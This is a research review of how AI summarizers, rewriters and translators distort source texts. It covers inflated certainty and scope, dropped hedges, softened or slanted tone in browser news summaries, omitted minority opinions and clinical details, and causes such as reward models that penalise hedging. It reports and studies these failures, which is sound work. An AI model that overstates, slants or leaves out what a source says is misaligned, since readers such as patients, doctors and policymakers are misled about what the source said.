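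These results are compatible because certainty and scope are different measures. In the constructed example, a model that always wrote "The drug reduced attacks in these 214 adults" would do badly on certainty and well on scope. The studies also used different models, tasks and comparison temperatures, and only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries came from temperature 0. Testing for a trade-off would require running the same models at the same temperatures and scoring every output for both certainty and scope. Until that is done, temperature 0 is a poor general safeguard, and many chatbots don't let users change the setting.

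The findings on prompts are harder to reconcile. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites. The first two instructions helped a little, though they are about as vague as the accuracy prompt that backfired in 2025. Newer models may follow such instructions better, or vague requests may make models better at preserving a claim's certainty but worse at preserving its scope.

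Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias toward sounding surer than the source. About 40% of the rewrites still changed the source's certainty, but the errors were split roughly evenly between too sure and not sure enough. That even split would help someone averaging over thousands of summaries, but it offers little to someone reading only one. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers give models a similarly specific instruction, to report results in the past tense, but they did not test it.

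### Spoken hedges and plain language

AI summaries can lose a speaker's doubts even when they add formal hedges. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, had a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "I wonder" and "might", fell from about 46 to 9 per 1,000 words. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries became more formal rather than simply more assertive.

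This affected how well a second model judged whether each video was medically sound. It missed 1 of the 64 misleading videos when given the full transcripts and 32 when given the summaries. It also recognized 8 of the 10 sound videos from the summaries, compared with 4 from the transcripts, which suggests that summarizing made every video look more credible. The sample is small and one researcher assigned all the labels, but the result is worrying for anyone who uses summaries to screen out bad advice.

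Plain-language rewriting can strengthen even an unhedged claim. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) used GPT-4o mini to simplify summaries of computer science papers for scientists in other fields. One original summary described a new model for analysing sentences as "an extension" of an older one. In the simplified version, the new method "improves upon" the older one, which adds a claim about quality.

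Readers found the simplified versions easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, a benefit that counting errors alone would not show. Im and Färber had experts edit 47 of the texts, with instructions to keep the strength and scope of the claims, but did not measure how often GPT-4o mini had changed either. The readers were from outside the field, so they would have had trouble noticing such changes.

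### How human writers compare

Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies of press releases, news and social media, which suggest that human writers also inflate about 30% of scientific findings. In their own news-style test, the share of sentences that models made surer ranged from 15.1% for GPT-5.4 to 49.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some models therefore appear to exaggerate less often than people and others more often, though the earlier studies used different definitions and materials.

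Real news reports about the same scientific findings offer a closer comparison. The judge found that certainty had changed, in either direction, in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the five models in the main test. This suggests that the models did more than copy journalists' habits. But the models were rewriting a single sentence on request, while the journalists may have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors.

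Human summaries do not always score higher than AI ones. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, scored AI-written scientific summaries at 88.9% for faithfulness and human-written plain-language summaries at 61.6%. The two sets covered different papers and were written for different readers. Plain-language writers often add background that the paper doesn't contain, and a strict check may count that as unsupported. The score also covers every kind of error, so it doesn't show whether AI or human writers are better at preserving the source's level of certainty.

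The human baseline may be changing as researchers use AI to write. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use and found that hedging fell by 22.8%, while assertive language stayed about the same. The timing is consistent with AI editing but does not prove that it caused the drop. If it did, some abstracts have already lost their hedges before anyone asks for a summary, and comparing a summary with its abstract would not reveal the loss.

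## Do AI summaries change emphasis, tone and what is left out?

A summary can keep the certainty and scope of every claim it repeats and still give a different impression from the original, because it leaves other claims out. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) prints an Amazon review of a Samsung tablet next to GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it. By a rough count, the review makes six points for the tablet and six against it.

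| | Points in the review | Points in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| For | Fun and useful for the price; customizable home pages; choice of apps; speed; good playback from the cloud; light and attractive | Customization; apps |
| Against | Only 8 GB of storage; awkward extra storage; unhelpful manual; connection problems; unimpressive speakers; battery drain | 8 GB of storage; extra storage; connection problems; battery drain |

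The review supports everything in the summary, but the summary covers 33% of the praise and 67% of the complaints. The researchers' classifier rated the review as neutral and the summary as negative. Someone who mainly streams films might buy the tablet after reading the review, but not after reading the summary.

The negative tone is still defensible. The reviewer was returning the tablet, and a friend summarizing the review would probably sound negative too.

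### Scoring a change of tone

Alessa and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Their framing-change rate is the share of pairs in which the two labels differ. To measure how often summaries favour the start of the source, they split each source into three equal parts, scored each part's similarity to the summary, and counted the cases in which the first part scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle.

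The sources were 1,000 electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. All four models were old or small even in July 2025, when the study appeared.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Start favoured, reviews | Start favoured, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
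| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

Most changes were a single step, to or from neutral. At most 4% of review summaries and 0.8% of interview summaries turned a positive text negative or a negative text positive. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which accounted for 21.2 percentage points of Phi-3 mini's 34.5%. The tablet review is unusual, since fewer than 1% of review summaries turned a neutral review negative. Among interview summaries, 8.9% to 13.1% turned a negative text neutral, and 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral text negative.

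The measure of how much summaries favour the start is cruder, because an interview often opens with the host explaining what it is about, and a good summary should resemble that part.

The researchers told Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and leave the sentiment alone, but this hardly helped. Its framing-change rate fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews. The share of review summaries that favoured the start of the review rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

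### Newer systems

The closest thing to a replication on recent systems is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), a study of the summary buttons in web browsers. In February and March 2026, the researchers used Microsoft Edge (with Copilot), Google Chrome (with Gemini) and Perplexity's Comet to collect summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets. They used GPT-5.2 to rate political slant, anger and fear, and a smaller classifier to rate negativity.

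| | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 60.8% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
| Negative | 49.1% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 38.3% |
| Some anger | 59.5% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Some fear | 77.6% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Summary sentences that the article supports | | 88.3% | 76.6% | 83.4% |

Edge had the most accurate sentences but also changed the anger and slant of the texts the most, so a high faithfulness score does not guarantee that the tone is preserved.

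The published counts imply that about 22% of the browser summaries changed an article from negative to not negative, or the reverse. The same calculation for the 2025 interviews gives 17% to 21%, so newer systems do not appear to change tone less often. But the browsers made articles less negative nearly four times as often as they made them more negative, while the older models' changes were split much more evenly between the two directions.

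Some of that 22% is probably measurement error. The negativity classifier agreed with a human coder on 85% of a small sample. If its mistakes on articles were independent of its mistakes on their summaries, it would label about 26% of pairs differently even if the tone never changed. But random mistakes would not produce a four-to-one imbalance, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than the 22% total.

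When summaries did become darker, they had usually dropped mitigating context or changed the order of the information. One article first reported that a fire was under control and then described how it started. The summaries began with the fire breaking out, and GPT-5.2 rated them as more fearful than the article.

### Political balance

On average, the browsers gave more neutral summaries of 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans, compared with 22.6% of articles critical of them. But for Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

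Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles with their summaries and concluded that the articles themselves explain at least part of the gap. Criticism of Republicans was often an article's whole subject, so a summary could hardly leave it out, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. Edge also seems to have its own slant. It softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two about equally. Edge also introduced its summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

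A summary can misrepresent an article by softening it. Comet reported that an article argued that blaming Trump was misleading, while Edge reported that the same article discussed whether Trump was responsible. Edge's wording makes an opinion piece sound like an even-handed report. Such a summary may well keep the author's one-sided choice of facts but drop the heated language that would have warned the reader about it.

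Xia and colleagues think less partisan and less upsetting news could be a benefit, but they also note that a journalist's tone can convey urgency. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) treats the loss of morally charged wording as a defect and offers a method that keeps more of that wording without lowering the summary's overall quality.

The browsers rarely added slant to neutral articles, 94.7% of which got neutral summaries. An earlier study, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), did find slant in AI summaries of news about five disputed issues in US politics. The 2025 version covers 20,344 articles and reports a consistent pro-Democratic tilt in several well-known models, strongest on gun control and healthcare.

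Models do worse when they have more freedom. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote news articles from collections of opinions, and neutral articles were rare even when the opinions were evenly balanced. Between 33% and 38% of the quotations reversed the speaker's position, although the models were told not to distort them. These rates don't apply to the browser buttons, which condense a finished article instead of writing one from many opinions.

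### Minority opinions

Governments and citizens' assemblies may want to use AI to summarize thousands of public comments, and a summary that omits a viewpoint could affect policy. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on this task. For two of the study's questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. A model trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

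Opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority scored lower with every model. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers instead used software to identify unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were only about 0.07 apart in overall score.

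Whether this is unfair depends on what the summary is for. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help brew kombucha, which a summary of 1,000 comments should leave out. But a policymaker needs to know about a position on tariffs held by one person in ten. An average score can't separate these cases, and the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. Even so, a small loss in one summary could matter if officials then summarize the summaries.

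### Omissions in medical notes

Counting omissions requires a judgment about what the reader needed. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts missing information as an omission only if it was necessary for safe and effective care. Medicine is a good field for studying omissions because doctors can at least roughly make that judgment.

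For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

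| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note. The two percentages differ by a factor of only a little over two because they have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

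The researchers reduced omissions by specifying what a doctor needs. Over one series of prompts, they added instructions to list every medicine with its dose, record allergies and include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0 in 25 notes, and minor ones from 130 to 54. They developed the prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the prompts may not eliminate major omissions in others. Most of the researchers list an affiliation with Tortus AI, which sells such tools.

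GPT-4 made more major errors when it extracted a list of facts before writing a note than when it used a structured prompt. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47, and major hallucinations from 4 to 25. Listing facts first had helped the LLM judges that Fox and colleagues tested, but a step that improves checking does not necessarily improve writing.

Doctors who use newer products also complain about gaps. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. In one serious hallucination, a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate".

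### Do people summarize any better?

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that clinicians' own notes contain an average of one error and four omissions. GPT-4 made fewer errors than that and left out about as much, although the two studies may have counted errors and omissions differently.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. A physician wrote one summary in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. Clinicians rated them without knowing which was which.

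| | GPT-4o | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14 | 14 |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The equal totals are misleading because the points GPT-4o gained for brevity offset those it lost for completeness. A doctor taking over a patient would presumably prefer a longer summary to one missing a needed detail, and the trust ratings are consistent with that preference.

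AI summaries sometimes fall further short of human ones in correctness than in completeness. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI notes scored 4.52 for correctness and physicians' notes 4.90, while the completeness scores were closer, at 4.00 and 4.16. AI does better in other comparisons. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a study of radiology reports and other clinical records found AI summaries comparable to those by medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

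An incomplete summary can also be useful as a draft. Stanford (2026) reported that an AI tool for writing discharge summaries was safe in a hospital pilot, and that doctors' burnout scores were lower when they used it. According to TechTarget, the researchers considered the tool's high omission rate the biggest remaining obstacle.

There is much less evidence on how human summarizers change tone. Neither Alessa and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues scored human summaries of the same texts, so their results can't show whether an editor would have softened the news less. The nearest comparison is a study of essay editing, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), in which people revising essays barely changed the emotional tone, while AI revisions increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. The browsers mostly removed emotion from news, so models don't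 change tone in the same direction in every task.

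## Why do models change meaning when asked to keep it?

The changes differ so much from task to task that a single cause is unlikely to explain them all. Researchers have proposed at least six causes, and several can affect the same text. Experiments that changed one factor and measured the result support some of these explanations. Others rest on correlations, which can't show whether removing the supposed cause would help.

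### Too few words

A short summary has room for few claims, and a sentence usually still reads well without its qualifiers. Suppose an app allows eight words for the constructed asthma sentence, which has 16. Here are three ways to use them:

| Eight-word version | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The drug was associated with fewer asthma attacks | The caution about cause | Adults, the number 214, "mild", 12 weeks |
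| The drug cut asthma attacks over 12 weeks | The length of the trial | The caution, adults, the number 214, "mild" |
| The drug cut attacks in mildly asthmatic adults | The group of patients | The caution, the number 214, 12 weeks |

"Was associated with fewer" takes four words and "cut" takes one, so overclaiming frees three words for something else.

Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But dropping "may" for any reason also shortens a sentence, so this correlation doesn't show whether brevity caused the added certainty or the reverse. A better test would be to give one model the same sentences with several word limits.

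Models also change the meaning of texts they have no reason to shorten, so compression can't be the whole explanation. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, researchers gave models human-written essays from 2021 and told them to make only grammar edits. The models still changed the meaning significantly.

### Instructions about genre

Asking a model to "write it for a newspaper" brings in newspaper conventions, including confident verbs and few hedges. In Belem and colleagues' main experiment, all five models changed certainty more often with the news prompt than with the paraphrase prompt. After the researchers accounted for differences in length, the news prompt also made claims sound more certain.

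The comparison is imperfect because only the paraphrase prompt told models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that follows this instruction has to replace "may" even where "may" is the right word. The instruction probably caused some distortion of its own, in which case the news style has a larger effect than the one measured.

Writing for a particular audience doesn't always increase distortion. On the X-ray sentences, four of the five models changed certainty less often when they wrote for patients than when they paraphrased. The patient prompt also included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, which may explain the difference.

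### Habits from the training text

Models learn newspaper conventions in training. The text used in pretraining, the first stage, includes science news that has already lost its hedges, so a model may learn that "discovered" is a likely word after "scientists have". Developers may then train it on example summaries. If those contain facts that the articles lack, the model learns to add facts when it summarizes.

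This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect, and the comparison with real news reports suggested that models do more than copy journalists. Belem and colleagues suggest that models distort scientific claims more than they distort X-ray reports because their training data includes similar scientific claims but not the individual patient's X-ray. However, only the science paraphrase prompt discouraged copying, so the difference in prompts could explain part of the gap.

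One experiment does show that training text can control hedging. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that works like this:

1. The model answers the same question many times, which gives an estimate of its confidence in each statement.
2. Software converts that confidence into a matching hedge.
3. The researchers train the model on its own answers with the hedges added and the content unchanged.

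According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), the method made the model's hedges match its confidence better. But these hedges express the model's doubt, and a summarizer has to preserve the author's. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training text caused the problem.

### Rewards for sounding confident

After pretraining, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a reward model to predict which answer people will choose, then train the language model to get high scores from it. If people or reward models rate hedged answers lower, the language model learns to avoid hedging.

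*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced overconfidence to this stage. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", before this training and fewer after it. This suggests that pretraining text was not the main source of overconfidence, at least when those older models answered questions.

The researchers also tested a public reward model on answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. The human choices behind the reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and people didn't favour expressions of certainty either. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) did find a preference for assertive answers when researchers deliberately varied assertiveness,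 and found that assertiveness distorted people's ratings of the errors in an answer.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested the reward model from the capital-cities experiment and four recent ones, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

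Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones. Subtracting it reduced the bias against hedges while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%, so the reward models evidently didn't need that bias to judge answers well.

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), in which Leng, Huang and colleagues changed the reward used to train language models. Ordinary reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher confidence rating. Training with such a reward made two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, worse at matching their stated confidence to their accuracy. A corrected reward reduced the problem. Compared with the ordinary reward, it lowered Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points on a set of maths problems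 and raised its accuracy on them by 2.73 points.

Reward models can learn to favour hedges too. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers in one training set happened to contain more hedges than the rejected ones. After a reward model was trained on that set, the correlation between its preferences and hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer and often had exclamation marks, so the test did not isolate the effect of hedging.

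In all these experiments, models answer questions, so a hedge describes what the model knows. Raters who can see a source text might well object if the model dropped a "may" from it. Belem and colleagues therefore treat preference training as a possible cause of certainty distortion, not an established one. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also mentions a 2023 study in which numerical confidence ratings became more accurate after preference training. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of scientific claims more often than it raised it, which we would not expect if preference training simply rewarded confidence. Researchers could test whether preference training is a cause by having the same model rewrite the same hedged sentences before and after it.

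### Neglect of the middle

Models often use the beginning and end of a long input more than the middle, partly because of how they process text. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the earliest tokens can influence everything that follows. The last token has the most direct connection to the output, and tokens in the middle have neither advantage.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this U-shaped pattern mathematically and reports that it exists before training, in a network with random weights. Standard pretraining did not remove it. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues developed a related theory and compared its predictions with the measured influence of each token in 30 model-dataset combinations. The predictions were about 85% closer to the measurements than those of two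 simpler versions of the theory.

Training also affects which part of an input a model recalls best. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall a whole list tended to start from the beginning, and models that had to recall the last few items did best near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks did worst in the middle. When the researchers disrupted the models' tendency to concentrate attention on the first few tokens, the advantage of early items disappeared.

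The pattern also appears in summaries. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that models summarized the beginning and end of long documents faithfully but neglected the middle. In all but one of the datasets in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), the content of the reference summaries came evenly from the whole document, yet every model drew too little evidence from the middle. This is evidence against the explanation that models neglect the middle because writers put the important material at the beginning and end. Training on documents with their parts shuffled could reduce the bias, though it made the citations and evidence worse.

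In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, in all six possible orders. An article scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on similarity of meaning to the summary when it came first. Word overlap and an entailment test showed no significant effect. A reader might not notice such a small bias in a single summary.

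Newer models handle some long inputs better. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a maths problem among other problems with worked solutions in inputs of about 64,000 tokens. When they moved the problem from the end to the middle, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8%, while that of its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%. The accuracy of three other recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) changed by 4 percentage points or less.

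But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four recent models lost 16 to 56 points at the lengths tested. Having many unanswered questions in a text makes it hard to tell which one to answer, a difficulty most articles don't pose. Models also don't always do worst with the middle of a text. In *MGAL* (2026), most models were best at restoring a missing sentence when it came from the middle of a document, perhaps because they relied on superficial clues in the nearby text.

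### Memory against the source

In the bridge example, the model's memory of the correct date won out over the newspaper. The source can also win.

Estimates of how often models favor their memory over the text vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In the first, by Longpre and colleagues (2021), models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In the second, by Xie and colleagues (2024), they followed the text 96% of the time. The first experiment swapped names in an existing passage, while the second used fluent passages that supported the false claim. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, though the second experiment presumably also used newer models. Since most articles are fluent, a current summarizer probably favors its memory far less than 47% of the time.

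A model that follows the text can give wrong answers when the text is false. *Three Regimes* also describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer questions from its own knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it was given a plausible but false passage.

*Task Matters* (2025) found that such conflicts lowered every model's performance except on tasks that required no knowledge. Paraphrasing one sentence probably requires little knowledge, while explaining a medical trial to a patient requires more.

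Memory doesn't seem to explain why models make claims sound more certain. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they believed each scientific claim and compared the answers with how the models had changed its certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, but it would be clearly positive if models strengthened the claims they believed and weakened the others. This result doesn't show whether memory alters names, dates and numbers.

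Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that resolve conflicts between its memory and the supplied text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2023 study which found that some attention heads, components that gather information from other tokens, favoured memory and others favoured the text. A 2025 study found that these heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one of them is not a dependable way to keep a model faithful to its source.

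### Would larger models help?

Experiments support some of the six causes more strongly than others. The causes also lead to different predictions for larger models, and these predictions are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Cause | Has anyone changed it and measured the effect? | Should a larger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Short outputs | No, the evidence is a correlation | Somewhat, by choosing better qualifiers, but the word limit stays the same |
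| Genre instructions | Yes, in rewriting | Not necessarily, since it may imitate the genre more closely |
| Training text | Yes, but only for hedges in answers | No, if it learns the same habits |
| Preference training | Yes, but only for confidence in answers | No, if the reward stays the same |
| Neglect of the middle | Yes, in summaries and other tasks | Probably |
| Conflict with memory | Yes, in question answering | Unclear, since it knows more but may also follow the source better |

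The results on certainty are as mixed as these predictions, with a clear improvement only among the Claude models.

A larger model has the best chance of helping with bias towards certain positions in the source, but even there the gain may be uneven. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) tested models that summarize several videos together. In one test with two short videos, GPT-5.4 covered the second much less fully than the first. The researchers suggest that stronger models can show larger gaps because they keep more detail from the positions they favour. Such a model could leave out less overall and still produce a more uneven summary.

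## What happens when a text is translated or passes through several models?

A translator has no word limit, so it doesn't need to drop hedges to save space. But it may still drop a hedge because the second language has no word with the same meaning.

Turkish has a verb ending for things the speaker heard about or inferred, and it is hard to translate into English even for a translator who wants to keep the doubt. In an example from *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026), "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali and implies that the speaker witnessed it, while "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" uses the ending for hearsay or inference. "Reportedly" would fit if somebody told the speaker and "evidently" if the speaker worked it out, but the Turkish doesn't specify which. If the translator just writes "Ahmet saw Ali", anyone who translates that back into Turkish will probably choose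 "gördü", which wrongly implies that the speaker saw it happen.

Modal verbs cause a different problem, since most have several meanings. In a constructed example, "The drug may reduce attacks" could become "Das Medikament kann Anfälle verringern" in German. This is an ordinary translation, but "kann" also means "is able to", so a German reader might think the drug has been shown to work.

### What translators do with hedges

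Human translators adjust hedges, partly because readers of different languages expect different amounts of hedging. *Contrastive Pragmatics and Translation*, a book on business and popular science writing, found systematic differences in hedging between English and German. Translators largely adapted their texts to German preferences, though the translations still showed the influence of the English. A hedge missing from a translation may therefore be a deliberate choice.

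The effect of losing a hedge also depends on its purpose. Kranich and Bicsár, in *These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results*, studied companies' letters to shareholders. Some hedges express real doubt, while others manage the writer's relationship with the reader, and the researchers often couldn't tell the two apart. Losing a hedge that expresses real doubt changes the forecast itself, not just the letter's tone. Translators sometimes drop such words altogether. *Evidential English adverbials and their French equivalents in a specialised parallel corpus*, a study of economics texts, notes that this erases their meaning.

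Automatic measures of machine translation quality may miss changes in how certain a claim sounds. *ACES* (2022) tests whether they detect such errors, using translations deliberately altered to replace "might" with "will" or to omit the modal verb. A developer relying on a measure that misses these errors could unknowingly release a translator that drops hedges.

There is little direct evidence on how current language models translate hedges. Belem and colleagues tested certainty only in English, and a large study of AI news assistants in 14 languages judged answers to questions, not translations.

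The closest evidence concerns how models use their own hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated each model's confidence from its repeated answers to the same question, then calculated its average confidence when it used a particular hedge.

The averages for different hedges were close together. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked hedges from least to most confident in a similar order across sets of questions, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation fell to 0.39 when the researchers left out unhedged statements. The model evidently separated hedged from unhedged statements much better than it separated one hedge from another. A model that treats "perhaps" and "probably" as interchangeable might also swap them in a translation. However, a model that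 translates has to convey the author's doubt rather than its own, so it could do badly on this test and still translate well.

### Translating there and back

Repeated translation makes small errors easier to see. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: news articles, book summaries and film scripts. After each round, they compared the new English version with the original. One measure was FActScore, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the claims. The researchers call this factuality, but it measures faithfulness, since they assumed that the originals were true.

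The table shows the average change in that score per round for the news articles. The score runs from 0 to 1.

| Language in between | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These rates are useful for ranking the languages but not for predicting a final score. A score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.038 a round for 100 rounds, so the average must give more weight to the steep early losses.

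One news article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the article into Thai and back. In the version from round 10, a bus was fined $50,000. By round 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation and the text included an explosion. By round 100, a small car had received the money. Most of the changes at each step were probably small, but Llama did not have the original in later rounds, so it could not detect that the driver was missing.

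Mohamed and colleagues suggest that models distort a text more when they have seen less of the other language in training. Similarity to English may also matter, but the two factors are hard to separate because French, German and Dutch are all close to English and common in training data. Comparing Chinese with Vietnamese doesn't settle the question, because in all three collections Llama did worse with Chinese and Mistral did slightly worse with Vietnamese.

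Chains with more languages lost information faster. When two models shared the work and each round went through French and Thai, the score after 10 rounds was 0.063, meaning that only about 6% of the claims in the new version had support in the original. When each round also went through Chinese and German, the score was 0.054. Both chains ended at 0.04. The difference at round 10 may be due entirely to the number of translations. The longer chain had done 50 by then, at five per round, and the shorter one had done 30, at three per round.

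Mixing models had no consistent effect. With Thai, a chain that used both Llama and Mistral did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, as one might expect from combining a stronger model with a weaker one.

Lowering the temperature made repeated translation much more faithful. When Llama translated 30 news articles into French and back repeatedly, faithfulness fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady at a temperature near zero, but kept falling at a temperature of 1. This is probably because a model near zero almost always gives the same output for the same input, so once a round returns the text unchanged, later rounds almost always will too.

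One of the articles was about fines for two football associations after a crowd booed their national anthems. After 100 rounds at a temperature near zero, the text still included this. At 0.75, it described the anthems themselves as offensive, and at 1 it mentioned only "incidents" before the match. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, made claims sound more certain, so a low temperature may preserve facts better than hedges.

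Stricter prompts also preserved more of the original. The simplest prompt only asked for a translation, the standard one also told the model to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest also prohibited adding, omitting or changing any detail. The lorry driver disappeared from the text under the standard prompt.

These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Current large models translate much better, so their rates are probably far lower. The ranking of languages may well have changed less.

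### One hundred relays

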